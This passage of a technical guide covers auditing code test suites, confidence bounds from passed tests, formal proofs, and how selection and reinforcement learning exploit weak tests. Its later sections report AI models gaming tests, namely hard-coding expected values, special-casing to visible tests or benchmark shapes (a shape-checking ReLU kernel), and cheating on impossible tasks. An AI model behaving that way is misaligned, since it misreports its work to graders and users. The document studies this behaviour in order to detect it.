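| The answers differed only by rounding | 15 | 589 |
| Every input that exposed the program was invalid | 0 | 589 |

Without these steps, about a fifth of the suspects would have been false alarms.

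For the last step, a language model wrote a validator for each problem from the statement alone, without seeing the inputs it would judge. The researchers used a validator only if it accepted all the official inputs and rejected an empty input. The validators also rejected all 416 deliberately invalid inputs they were tested on.

Of the 589 programs, 545 gave wrong answers and 44 crashed. As a further check, a language model wrote new solutions to the problems and ran them on the inputs that had exposed the faults. These solutions gave the expected answer in every case.

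Some of the inputs were tiny. In one problem, a program has to find the length of the longest piece of text that occurs twice without overlapping. For the text "aa", the answer is 1, but one accepted program returned 0. In another problem, an accepted program printed 3 instead of 2 for the input 3.

The 589 programs are 2.9% of those audited. The five agents together found 906 wrong programs, or 4.4%. Individual agents found between 514 and 597, so even the best one found only about two-thirds of the combined total. Invalid inputs were a much bigger problem for the other agents than for Codex. The 2.9% and 4.4% figures are minimums, since there may be faults that none of the agents exposed. They also apply only to this sample of the first accepted programs for each problem.

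#### Were the agents' tests better than the official ones?

The official suites were still slightly stronger when used alone. Xie and colleagues also ran all the suites on 26,682 programs that the official tests had originally rejected. They counted only wrong answers and crashes, because running times depend on the computer.

| Test suite | Known wrong programs caught |
|---|---|
| Official tests | 93.6% |
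| The five agents | 91.9% to 93.2% |
| Random inputs, up to 50 per problem | 82.7% |

The official suites caught 1,136 of these programs that Codex's suites missed. They didn't reach 100% mainly because some of the programs failed the official tests only by running out of time.

This comparison favors the official suites because it includes only programs that had already failed one of them, while the audit of accepted programs is biased against them since all of its programs had passed. Neither gives a neutral estimate of which suite is stronger. Together they show that the two kinds of suite miss different faults, so a grader who has both should use both.

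Xie and colleagues compared agent-written test suites with other generated suites on new problems that have no public official tests. They used 63 wrong programs that had passed the sample tests, written by language models for 41 recent Codeforces problems. With up to 50 inputs per problem, the suites by Anthropic's Claude Code agent caught 95.2% of these programs, compared with 80.9% for the *CodeContests+* method and 45.3% for random inputs. The real detection rates are probably lower, because the set included only faults that at least one of the compared suites had exposed.

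### How to audit a suite

A grader can run a similar audit on a much smaller scale. Auditing the tests for a single function requires a reference solution, a few other correct solutions and a collection of wrong ones.

1. **Run known correct solutions.** Each of them should pass every test. Use solutions that work in different ways, and settle any failure by checking the input and running a brute-force solution.

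2. **Plant wrong solutions.** Failed attempts by language models are the most realistic source. The grader can add mutants of the reference solution and functions that misread the task in a plausible way, for example by counting positions from one. Each should differ from the reference on at least one valid input, or it isn't known to be wrong. Set some of them aside, preferably from models or people who contributed nothing to the rest.

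3. **Run the suite on the remaining wrong solutions.** Record the share that it rejects, separately for each kind of fault. An overall figure of 95% could hide the fact that the suite misses every function that is too slow.

4. **Examine the survivors.** Run each surviving function and the reference solution on the suite's own inputs and compare the outputs directly. If they differ, the suite triggers the fault but its check is too weak, perhaps because of a wrong expected output or a loose tolerance. If they agree on every input, the suite needs a new input. If people disagree about whether the function is wrong at all, the task description needs repair.

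5. **Repair the suite.** Add tests for the whole class of faults and not just for the one function that survived. To catch candidate C, for example, a grader should add lists of several different lengths above six, with odd numbers in the later even positions. Then run the correct solutions again, since a new test may reject them.

6. **Run the wrong solutions that were set aside.** The suite will reject the ones used for the repairs almost by design, so only the others give a fair measure of its strength. If it rejects all 20 of them, it could still miss up to 14% of similar faults at the 95% confidence level. If some survive and lead to further repairs, the grader needs new wrong solutions for the next measurement.

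Step 4 can be difficult because the grader has to find an input that exposes a particular fault. Yang and colleagues also gave this task to their expert contestants and language models. The experts found such an input for 93.3% of the wrong programs, and the best model did so for 43.8%. A grader can often find a difference without understanding the fault by running the wrong function and the reference solution on many small or random inputs.

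Coding agents can now do much of this work. In the AtCoder audit, Codex took about 13 minutes on a typical problem. It wrote its own wrong solutions for all 106 problems, and for 103 of those problems it searched for inputs on which a wrong solution and the reference disagreed. But planting faults may be more useful for measuring a suite than for building one. In a separate experiment on 24 problems, Xie and colleagues stopped telling an agent which planted solutions its inputs had exposed. After the first five inputs, each new input caught another 2.5% of the known wrong programs on average, compared with 2.6% when the agent had that information.

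## How many test inputs are enough?

The number of inputs needed depends on the highest failure rate the grader will accept. If a function passes about 300 random inputs without a failure, the grader can be 95% confident that it fails on less than 1% of inputs of that kind. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 inputs. A few well-chosen inputs often find more faults than hundreds of random ones, but the grader can't use them to calculate such a limit.

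### What a run of passes rules out

A function with failure rate θ passes one random test with probability 1 − θ. If the grader draws each input independently from the same distribution, the function passes n tests with probability

P(n passes) = (1 − θ)ⁿ.

A function that fails on half of all inputs passes ten tests about once in a thousand times, while one that fails on 1% of inputs passes 90% of the time.

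The upper bound on the failure rate θ is the rate at which a function would have only a 5% chance of passing every test. For ten tests, solving (1 − θ)¹⁰ = 0.05 gives θ ≈ 0.26. A function with a higher failure rate would pass all ten less than 5% of the time, so ten passes rule out failure rates above 26% at the 95% confidence level.

| Tests, all passed | Upper bound on the failure rate, 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
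|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 3 | 63% | 78% |
| 10 | 26% | 37% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| 299 | just under 1% | 1.5% |
| 4,603 | 0.07% | just under 0.1% |

For 30 or more tests, the 95% bound is close to 3/n. Solving the same equation for n shows that a bound of θ₀ requires n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − θ₀) tests, rounded up.

The last row comes from a real nuclear reactor, described by Littlewood and Wright (1997) in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*. The target for its shutdown software was at most one failure per 1,000 demands. The operator planned to run 5,000 simulated emergencies without a failure, although 4,603 would have been enough for 99% confidence.

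This calculation doesn't apply to MBPP's three assertions, because people chose them rather than drawing them at random. Three randomly drawn assertions would give a bound of 63%.

### How to read the bound

A 95% bound of 26% comes from a method that gives a bound at or above the true failure rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the function's failure rate is below 26%. To calculate that chance, the grader needs to say how likely each failure rate was before testing.

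If every rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand, the probability that the rate is below θ₀ after n passes is

1 − (1 − θ₀)ⁿ⁺¹.

The result is almost the same as before: the reactor requires 4,602 passes instead of 4,603. This starting assumption poorly fits code from a strong model, which is often exactly right, because it gives perfect correctness a probability of zero, and no number of passes can raise that.

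Littlewood and Wright also warn against treating a 99% bound as nearly certain, because there is still a 1% chance that the failure rate is above the bound, and it could be far above. They prefer to calculate the chance that the software will run for a given period of use without failing. Under the same starting assumption, a function that has passed n tests passes the next m with probability (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 4,602 passes, it has only a 50% chance of passing another 4,602 inputs without a failure.

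#### The inputs have to resemble those in use

The bound holds only for the distribution from which the test inputs were drawn. Suppose a grader tests candidate C, which reads only positions 0, 2 and 4, on 299 random lists of up to six elements. C passes every test, so the 1% bound on its failure rate is valid for such lists, but on lists of twenty elements it fails 99% of the time.

*Release Testing for Probable Correctness* (Hamlet, 1985) gives the example of a program that reads radar signals. Real signals have a structure that almost no random input has, so tests on uniformly random inputs indicate little about how the program performs in use. Recorded signals would be better test inputs.

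Hamlet was also suspicious of how few tests the formula above requires. If a program passes 45 tests, the formula gives 90% confidence that it fails on less than 5% of inputs, whether it has three lines or a million. This is correct for random inputs from the chosen distribution. But a large program usually has many special cases that each come up rarely, so it can get several of them wrong and still have a low overall failure rate.

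Testing each region of the input domain separately helps but takes more tests. A bound of 1% in each of three regions takes 3 × 299 = 897 tests. To be 95% confident that all three bounds hold at once, the grader needs 408 tests per region, or 1,224 in total.

#### Why passes never prove correctness

A faulty function can pass any number of random tests, because (1 − θ)ⁿ is greater than zero for any failure rate θ below 100%. The `cube_of_sum` function that fails only when a = 12345 would pass 4,603 random tests with probability 0.995.

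Hamlet distinguished a program that is "probably correct" from one that is unlikely to fail in use, and proposed how many tests would be needed to establish the first without assuming anything about how people use the program. The proposal relies on a theorem about events that have at least a fixed chance of occurring in each trial. A fault that affects too few inputs to reach that chance can go undetected, so the tests still only limit the failure rate rather than giving the probability that the program is correct.

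#### When a test fails

If a model repairs a function after a failed test, the grader has to decide how many new tests the repaired version must pass. Repeating only the original test is too lenient if the failure came early, because a poor function that gets enough attempts will eventually pass.

Littlewood and Wright's rule counts all the tests run so far, including those before a failure. For the reactor's target, one failure raises the total required from 4,602 to 6,635, and two raise it to 8,402. A program that fails on test 1,000 must therefore pass another 5,635 after the repair, while one that fails on test 4,602 must pass another 2,033.

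The rule ignores that a repair may introduce a new fault. This is a serious problem with language models, which may rewrite the whole function to fix one line. The earlier passes then came from a different program, so the grader should not count them.

### The 1,000 programs again

In the earlier example, 600 of a model's 1,000 programs were correct, 200 failed on 90% of inputs and 200 failed on 5%. With one random test, 810 of them passed. The table shows the expected results with more tests, using a fresh set of independent inputs for each program.

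| Tests per program | Badly wrong programs that pass | Subtly wrong programs that pass | Measured pass rate | Share of passing programs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 190 | 81% | 74% |
| 10 | 0 | 120 | 72% | 83% |
| 50 | 0 | 15 | 61.5% | 97.5% |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 60.1% | 99.8% |

With ten tests, all the badly wrong programs fail but 120 of the 200 subtly wrong ones pass, so the score is still 12 points too high. With 100 tests, the score is almost exactly right.

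These numbers depend on how often the subtly faulty programs fail. If those 200 programs failed on 0.1% of inputs instead of 5%, 181 of them would pass all 100 tests. The measured pass rate would be 79.8% with ten tests and 78.1% with 100, which is still 18 points too high. A score that barely falls as tests are added is therefore weak evidence that the suite is large enough.

### Why further tests of the same kind add less

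On average, the wrong programs in the original example fail 47.5% of random tests. If each failed at that rate, ten tests would miss 0.16% of them. Ten tests actually miss 30%, because the programs that pass the first few tests are mostly the subtly wrong ones, which are likely to pass the next few too.

Test results across a collection of programs are therefore correlated, even if the grader draws every input independently. Inputs that resemble each other add to the correlation. Ma and colleagues estimate its effect with the formula mentioned earlier, by which n tests with an average correlation of ρ are worth about

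n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones.

The formula comes from survey research, where interviewing ten members of one family yields less information than interviewing ten strangers. If each test catches a wrong program with probability d, the share of n tests that catch it has a variance of

d(1 − d)(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

For m independent tests, the variance would be d(1 − d)/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the formula.

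As n grows, the number of independent tests approaches 1/ρ. Ma and colleagues conclude that the share of wrong programs caught can't rise above about

1 − (1 − d)^(1/ρ).

The next table works this out for d = 0.2 and ρ = 0.1.

| Tests | Equivalent independent tests | Wrong programs caught | Caught if the tests were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 5.3 | 69% | 89% |
| 50 | 8.5 | 85% | over 99.99% |
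| 100 | 9.2 | 87% | over 99.99% |
| No limit | 10 | 89% | 100% |

Doubling the suite from 50 to 100 tests catches only another 2% of the wrong programs.

#### How far to trust the ceiling

The calculation assumes that all tests are about equally likely to catch a fault, and that one average correlation can stand in for every pair of tests. It also assumes that two suites with the same variance have the same chance of catching nothing. This last assumption is the weakest, because the variance in the number of failed tests doesn't determine how often that number is zero.

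Among the 1,000 programs, ten tests catch 70% of the 400 wrong ones, and 100 tests catch 99.7%. The formula gives a ceiling of only 59%, because d is 0.475 and ρ is about 0.72 for the wrong programs. It underestimates the value of more tests here because every wrong program fails on at least 5% of inputs, so enough tests will catch them all.

Ma and colleagues' measurements show diminishing returns. On their 270 recent contest problems, going from 20 to 50 random tests raised the share of wrong submissions caught from 77.8% to 81.1%. With SAGA, their method of building tests from people's solutions, the same increase raised the share from 85.7% to 90.6%, so 20 SAGA tests caught more wrong submissions than 50 random ones. The measurements fit their formula but don't confirm it, because a mixture of easy and subtle faults would produce a similar curve.

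### How 16 tests replaced 764

HumanEval+ has 764 tests per task, which take a long time to run on many programs. Liu and colleagues therefore looked for a small subset that would reject nearly all the programs that the full set rejects. They listed what each test achieved and then used greedy set covering, repeatedly choosing the test that added the most to the tests already chosen, until no test added anything.

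They tried three definitions of what a test achieves: the branches of the reference solution it executes, the mutants it kills, and the wrong programs written by language models it rejects. When they evaluated a model, they left out that model's own wrong programs, since a grader wouldn't have them in advance. The table shows the results for GPT-4. The last column is calculated from the published scores.

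| Tests used | Average tests per task | GPT-4's score | Wrong programs caught that HumanEval had passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original HumanEval | 9.6 | 88.4% | 0 |
| Chosen for branch coverage | 11.3 | 86.0% | 4 |
| Chosen for mutants killed | 11.4 | 82.9% | 9 |
| Chosen for other models' wrong programs | 13.8 | 78.7% | 16 |
| Chosen for all three | 16.1 | 78.0% | 17 |
| Full HumanEval+ | 764.1 | 76.2% | 20 |

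Each reduced suite includes the original tests and adds six or seven per task. Those additions caught 17 of the 20 wrong programs that about 750 added tests had caught. Coverage alone was a poor guide to which tests to keep.

The savings come only after someone has built the large suite and run it on many models. Tests chosen by past mistakes also work less well for models that make new mistakes. The reduced suite overstated the scores of GPT-4 and ChatGPT by 1.8 points each, but those of the weaker models by at most 0.6 points. A suite reduced in 2023 might miss many of the faults in current models' programs.

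Chosen tests also don't support the confidence bounds above. The reduced suite may be nearly as strict as 764 tests, but a grader can't put n = 16 into the formula and conclude that a passing function fails on less than 17% of inputs. Using both kinds of test makes sense for a short function. The chosen tests find the likely faults, and 3,000 random ones take three seconds if each run takes a millisecond.

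### How many tests do the known faults require?

In *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) calculate a number of tests guaranteed to catch a given collection of wrong programs. They use this number to build TC-Bench, a benchmark for methods that generate tests.

They start with a table with one row for each wrong program and one column for each test. An entry is 1 if the program fails the test and 0 if it passes. In the small example below for the odd-elements task, candidate B doesn't check for oddness, C reads only positions 0, 2 and 4, and a new candidate, D, reads only positions 0 and 2.

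| Wrong program | Test 1: [30, 13, 24, 321] | Test 2: [1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1] | Test 3: [2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 7] |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In every row, the entry for test 3 is the sum of the other two. If we know how these programs did on tests 1 and 2, we can work out how they did on test 3.

The *rank* of the table is the number of columns left after we remove, one at a time, each column that is a weighted sum of the others. The rank here is 2, and tests 1 and 2 together catch all three programs.

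This works for any such table. Suppose its rank is R, and we keep R columns from which we can calculate all the others. If a program passed those R tests, its entries in those columns would be 0. Every other entry in its row is a weighted sum of those zeros, so it would be 0 too, and the program would have passed every test. But each wrong program in the table fails at least one test, so it must fail at least one of the R tests we kept.

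The rank is an upper limit, so fewer tests may be enough. In the example, test 3 alone catches all three programs, though it doesn't separate B from C as tests 1 and 2 do. Luo and colleagues excluded from TC-Bench any problem where a single test catches every wrong program, which was about 5% of their original problems.

TC-Bench contains 877 contest problems and 9,347 wrong programs. The number of wrong programs kept for each problem equals that problem's rank, so the average rank is about 11. The rank is below 20 for most problems and close to 30 for a few.

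#### What the rank leaves out

The guarantee covers only the wrong programs in the table. A function that ignores everything after position 6 passes all three tests in the example, so its row contains only zeros. Adding that row doesn't change the rank, and the two tests that were enough for the other programs miss this one. To catch it, the grader needs another test, such as a list of nine ones, which adds a new column to the table.

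The table also depends on which tests it includes. Luo and colleagues used official contest tests, which they treated as complete. Xie and colleagues audited such tests and found that they accept some wrong programs, so the true number of different faults is probably higher.

The method is more useful for measuring a suite. Large collections of wrong programs contain many copies of the same easy mistakes, which make a suite look stronger than it is. On a sample of 100 problems, tests generated with Claude 4 caught nearly 100% of the full collection of wrong programs, but only a little over 50% of those in TC-Bench. For TC-Bench, Luo and colleagues kept one program for each independent pattern of failures and removed programs that failed more than 80% of the tests, so the lower figure describes performance on varied and fairly difficult faults rather than on a typical sample of wrong programs.

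### Testing every input

If the input domain is small enough, a grader can test all of it. A function of two 8-bit numbers has only 65,536 possible inputs. At a million tests per second, testing every input takes about 72 minutes for a function of one 32-bit number and about 585,000 years for a function of two.

For a small domain, testing every input is also more efficient than random testing. A grader needs 365 tests to check a date function on every valid date of an ordinary year. Random draws often repeat dates, so the grader would need 1,092 draws for a 95% chance of testing one particular date.

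A list can be any length unless the task sets a maximum, so the grader can test only part of the domain. Candidate C is correct on all 111,111 lists of up to five digits. Testing all 11,111,111 lists of up to seven digits takes about 11 seconds at the same speed and shows that C is wrong, but it would still miss the function that ignores everything after position 6.

### Proving a function correct

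A proof can cover infinitely many inputs by reasoning about the code. For example, the loop version of the odd-elements function starts with a total of zero and visits positions 0, 2, 4 and so on, adding each odd number it finds. We can prove it correct by showing that, after every step, the total equals the sum of the odd numbers at the positions visited so far.

This is true at the start, when the loop has visited no positions and the total is zero. If it is true before a step, it is true afterwards, because the step adds the next number exactly when that number is odd. The loop ends when it has visited every even position in the list, so the final total is the required answer. The argument holds for a list of any length. For candidate C, the argument fails at the end, because the loop stops at position 4 even if the list continues.

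In formal verification, people or programs write such arguments in a precise language, and a program called a proof checker confirms every step. In 2023, Liu and colleagues thought a general verifier for benchmark problems was too difficult to build. Language models have since become able to write the proofs. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that this task suits them because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model can try again.

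#### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest such effort so far. Working with the verification company Theorem, Anthropic used its model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs software on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to look for crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's proofs instead cover every input under 64 MB for 239 of the small programs that feed inputs to the libraries. Testing all of those inputs would be impossible, because the number of them has more than 150 million digits.

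The proofs are 180 million lines long according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026), and a billion lines long according to *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026). Either length is too much for a person to read, but no one has to because the checker reads the proofs.

#### What a proof takes from its specification

A proof shows that a program meets its *specification*, a precise statement of what the program must do. Claude's proofs for the libraries show that the programs finish without crashes, memory errors or failed assertions, but not that they return the right answers. For example, an odd-elements function that always returns 0 would meet a no-crash specification.

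To prove a function correct for grading, someone has to specify the right output for every input. That specification serves as the oracle and can be wrong in the same ways. If it counts positions from one when it should count from zero, the proof checker will accept a proof that the wrong function is correct. If it leaves out the same parentheses as HumanEval's date-validation function, a function that rejects December 31 will satisfy it.

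Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the main obstacle is now choosing the specification and assumptions rather than writing proofs. They write for a company that sells verification services, but the argument is sound. It matters less for short functions with clear descriptions, since a few lines are often enough to state what the function should return.

A proof also depends on assumptions about how the computer or programming language behaves. The loop proof above assumes that dividing an odd number by 2 leaves a remainder of 1. This is true for negative numbers in Python, but in Java `-3 % 2` gives −1, so the same function would skip every negative odd number.

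Claude's proofs reduce this risk by covering the compiled code, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct. As Keles points out, they still depend on the models of the processor and operating system, and on the proof checker. Keles recommends stating a program's verified properties instead of calling the whole program "verified".

Testing can find faults in the parts of a system that a proof assumes are correct. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes ran generated inputs through a verified version of zlib, a data-compression library. The tests exposed a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its reserved memory. The fault was in Lean's runtime, supporting code that the program needed to run but the proof did not cover.

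## What changes when tests are used to select or train the code?

A test suite can be good enough to grade one attempt but too weak to choose among thousands. If a model writes one program per task, the rare wrong program that passes raises its score only slightly. But if someone generates programs until one passes, or trains a model to pass more often, the suite removes nearly all the wrong programs it can detect, and most of the programs that remain may be wrong in ways it can't detect.

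### Drawing programs until one passes

Suppose each program a model writes for a difficult task has a 1% chance of being correct, a 2% chance of being wrong but passing the test suite, and a 97% chance of failing it. This suite works well for grading single attempts. It catches about 98% of the wrong programs, and the model scores 3% instead of 1%.

Now suppose a user draws programs until one passes, and keeps that one. The probability that it is correct is

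P(correct | accepted) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.02) = 1/3.

Drawing more programs makes it more likely that at least one passes. Each program has a 3% chance of passing, so the chance is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26%, with ten programs and 95% with a hundred. But the accepted program is correct only one time in three, however many are drawn, because each draw has the same odds. With a stronger suite that accepted 0.2% of incorrect programs instead of 2%, the accepted program would be correct 83% of the time. A stronger model would also help. If it were right 60% of the time, about 99% of the programs accepted by the original suite would be correct.

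Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested whether a weak, cheap model could match a strong one through repeated attempts. They drew at least 200 programs per HumanEval task from most models, selected programs using the original tests, and checked them with HumanEval+. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. Many of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited samples.

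One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Much of the overall effect came from a minority of tasks with poor tests, so repairing those test suites would help more than sampling more programs.

#### Why more attempts can make things worse

Real collections of tasks contain both easy and hard ones. In this example, 500 tasks are easy and 500 are hard. On an easy task, each program has a 50% chance of being correct and a 1% chance of being a false accept. On a hard task, the chances are 1% and 2%, as above. For each task, the user keeps the first program that passes, or gives up after a fixed number of attempts.

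| Maximum attempts per task | Correct programs kept | Wrong programs kept | Share of kept programs that are wrong | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 255 | 15 | 6% | 240 |
| 6 | 511 | 65 | 11% | 446 |
| 100 | 649 | 327 | 34% | 322 |

The first few attempts solve nearly all the easy tasks. Later attempts go almost entirely to the hard ones, where two out of three accepted programs are wrong. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the user should stop after six attempts, even if further attempts cost nothing.

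Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern on HumanEval. When they counted a wrong program as four times as harmful as a correct one was useful, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared. For some models, though, the share of wrong programs rose only slowly with more attempts, and they could not explain why. Their models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact limits are out of date.

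Choosing the fastest passing program is riskier than choosing the first, because a program that skips part of the work is often faster. Suppose 5% of the programs that pass a test are wrong and run faster than any correct one. The fastest of five passing programs is then wrong with probability 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%.

### Training a model to pass tests

Reinforcement learning assigns a reward to each program a model writes, then updates the model to make programs with high rewards more likely. The reward is usually 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise.

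A common training method compares the rewards of several programs for the same task. If two out of eight pass, the average reward is 0.25, so each passing program scores 0.75 above average and each failing one 0.25 below. Training then makes the two passing programs more likely. If one of them is a false accept, training reinforces it as much as the correct one. A false reject makes a correct program less likely.

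Drawing more programs doesn't change the model, so the probability of a false accept stays at 2% per program, but training can raise it. In the simplest case, training increases the probability of every passing program in the same proportion. The model in the example starts with two false accepts for every correct program and keeps that ratio, so after training almost all of its programs pass but only a third are correct. The result could be worse if the model learns a shortcut that works on many tasks, or better if what it learns from correct programs carries over to other tasks more easily.

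#### Stronger tests for a training set

*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, from July 2026, shows how hard it is to strengthen training tests without rejecting correct code. The researchers sampled 300 contest problems and generated new tests for 257 of them. With the new tests, the average share of known wrong solutions that passed fell from 8.27% to 2.11%, but the share of known correct solutions that passed also fell, from 99.99% to 89.98%.

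The results varied widely between problems. For one problem, the enlarged suite cut the share of the 1,233 wrong solutions that passed from 53% to 5%, and all 192 correct solutions still passed. For 20 others, more than half of the correct solutions failed the enlarged suite.

These figures describe the new tests before filtering. The researchers then removed tests that too many correct solutions failed or could not finish in time. They kept a problem only if at least five correct solutions remained, no more than a quarter of the correct solutions had been lost, and fewer than 5% of the wrong solutions passed. This filtering gives cleaner rewards but may favor easy problems, because problems with subtle edge cases are the most likely to be dropped. People also wrote the known solutions, and a model in training may make mistakes that none of them made.

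#### Do better tests produce a better model?

He et al. trained two copies of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on the same set of about 5,000 problems. One copy received rewards based on tests from TACO, an earlier dataset, and the other based on tests from HardTests. They then evaluated both copies on 105 LiveCodeBench problems.

A second experiment trained three copies of the original model without rewards. Each copy learned to imitate one of five solutions sampled from the original model for each problem. The first copy learned from solutions that passed HardTests, the second from solutions that failed, and the third from solutions chosen at random.

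| Version of Qwen3-4B | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Rewarded for passing TACO's tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| Rewarded for passing HardTests | 39.4% | 64.8% |
| Imitating solutions that passed HardTests | 36.0% | 60.0% |
| Imitating solutions that failed HardTests | 34.0% | 54.9% |
| Imitating solutions chosen at random | 32.8% | 57.1% |

Better tests gave better results in both experiments, but the evidence is limited. The two rewarded copies differed most clearly in pass@10, by eight problems out of 105, and by fewer than three problems in pass@1. All three imitation copies had a lower pass@1 than the original model, and random solutions did more harm than failing ones, which suggests that differences of a point or two mean little.

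The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of false accepts. On programs by another Qwen model, TACO's tests failed 21% of the correct ones, while HardTests failed 8%. Missing rewards for correct code may have hurt the copy trained on TACO as much as rewards for wrong code did.

*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* found no such benefit when it added correctness tests to the reward. On LiveCodeBench, pass@1 went from 56.4% to 55.3% for a 32-billion-parameter model and from 44.2% to 42.6% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Both differences are within the paper's estimate of the variation between repeated training runs.

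One possible reason is that the original tests were already adequate for many problems. On the median problem, they accepted only 0.6% of wrong solutions. LiveCodeBench may also miss some of the improvement, since its own tests accept some wrong programs. Together, the two studies suggest that replacing poor tests can help training, while adding tests to a fairly good suite may make little difference.

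### Code fitted to visible tests

In many tasks, a model can see some of the tests and write code that passes them without solving the task. Anthropic (2025) distinguishes two forms of this in its system card (a safety report) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Hard-coding means returning the expected values directly, as the Woodall program did. Special-casing means writing a solution that is not general enough.

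It is often unclear whether a wrong program was fitted to the tests or contains a mistake. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) avoids this problem by changing the tests so that they contradict the task description. A program that follows the description must fail, so a pass shows that the model fitted its code to the tests or interfered with them.

Reiter (2025), in *do llms cheat on benchmarks*, gives the example of a suite that requires f(2) to equal both 4 and 5. No ordinary function can pass, but this one does:

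```python
calls = 0

def f(x):
    global calls
    calls = calls + 1
    return 4 if calls == 1 else 5
```

The function ignores its input and counts how often the tests have called it.

Current models still cheat. NIST, the US standards institute, found that some leading models cheated on most of the impossible tasks, and that more capable models generally did so more often. One exception is Claude Mythos Preview, which cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, compared with 45.0% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, according to its system card (Anthropic, 2026). Telling the models not to cheat lowered the rates to 20.0% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) reports that nearly every model tested on hard repository tasks tried to find the existing answer instead of working it out.

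These rates come from impossible tasks, where no legitimate solution passes the tests. They don't measure how often models fit code to tests on ordinary tasks, which a strong model can usually solve. A model may also reasonably assume that the test is right and the description is wrong, unless its instructions specify which to follow.

Training on test results may contribute to models exploiting loopholes. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, cites a comparison of two related DeepSeek models on tasks that involve using tools. The model with more reinforcement learning exploited loopholes in 13.9% of cases, and the other in 0.6%. The survey treats this as suggestive evidence from one model family. It recommends that such studies report whether the model could inspect the tests and whether the behavior continues once the loophole is closed.

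### Shortcuts in GPU kernels

KernelBench combines several of these risks. Its prompt shows the model the code that generates the test inputs, including their sizes and range of values, and faster kernels score higher. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined how seven recent models used this information. Each model wrote five kernels per problem, and only the fastest passing kernel counted.

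On the ReLU problem, GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that works like this:

```python
def relu(x):
    if x.shape == (4096, 393216):
        return x
    return ordinary_relu(x)
```

The benchmark tests only the shape in the second line. Its inputs are all between 0 and 1, where ReLU changes nothing, so the kernel returns the right answer without doing any work. The benchmark scored it as 374 times faster than PyTorch, the standard library that the kernels are compared with.

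Testing other shapes exposed the faulty softmax kernel described earlier, but it would miss the fault in the ReLU kernel, which works correctly at every other shape. To catch it, a test has to keep the shape and change the values. Zhang and colleagues did this with a hidden suite that uses the original inputs and three copies, multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1 respectively. The copy multiplied by −1 exposed the most faults.

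On 35 of the 250 problems (14%), at least one model's kernel passed the standard test but failed the hidden suite. This is the share of problems, not of kernels, since one such failure among the seven models was enough for a problem to count. Some failures were ordinary numerical mistakes. One kernel calculated a variance by subtracting two nearly equal numbers, which was accurate enough for the usual inputs but not for larger or smaller ones.

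GPT-5.5's kernels averaged 1.43 times PyTorch's speed under the old evaluation and 0.88 times under the new one. Most of the drop came from turning on a hardware feature that speeds up PyTorch. The hidden tests mattered mainly for single operations such as ReLU.

#### What the hidden suite missed

Zhang and colleagues then asked two language models to read the 453 kernels that passed the hidden suite and still beat PyTorch. Both models flagged the same six, and the researchers judged four of them to be hacks.

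One of the four kernels multiplies each row of a table by a target, 1 or −1, that the task assigns to a column. It then subtracts each product from 1, replaces any negative result with zero, and averages the results over the whole table. For the table below, with targets 1 and −1, the correct average is 0.6, but the kernel returns 1.0.

| | Column 1 (target 1) | Column 2 (target −1) |
|---|---|---|
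| Row 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Row 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The benchmark's table has about a billion random entries, and its rows and columns differ only by chance. The two averages are therefore almost equal, and more random tables of the same kind would not expose the fault. A table whose columns differ, like the small one above, would expose it.

A second case is more debatable. The kernel computes the running product of a long row of numbers and stops when it is exactly zero. Every later product is also zero unless infinity or NaN appears later in the row, so calling this kernel a hack makes sense only if the task includes such values.

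The count of four may also be too low. Eight more kernels that only one of the models flagged contained incorrect algebra, but their outputs happened to stay within the tolerance. These kernels are wrong even if no one intended a shortcut.

#### Is code for one fixed size wrong?

The other two kernels that both models flagged handle only inputs of limited size. One loops over at most 64 channels (separate layers of numbers) because the task has exactly 64. With more channels, it would silently ignore the rest.

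The models labeled this a hack because they were instructed to check whether a kernel was correct for arbitrary inputs. Zhang and colleagues disagreed, because fixing the number of repetitions lets the compiler write out every step in advance and keep intermediate values in the processor's fastest memory. This kernel ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch, and human experts use the same technique, so the hidden suite never changes the shapes.

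The audit described earlier took the opposite view and criticized KernelBench for testing only one shape. As in that case, the kernel is wrong only if the input domain includes other sizes.

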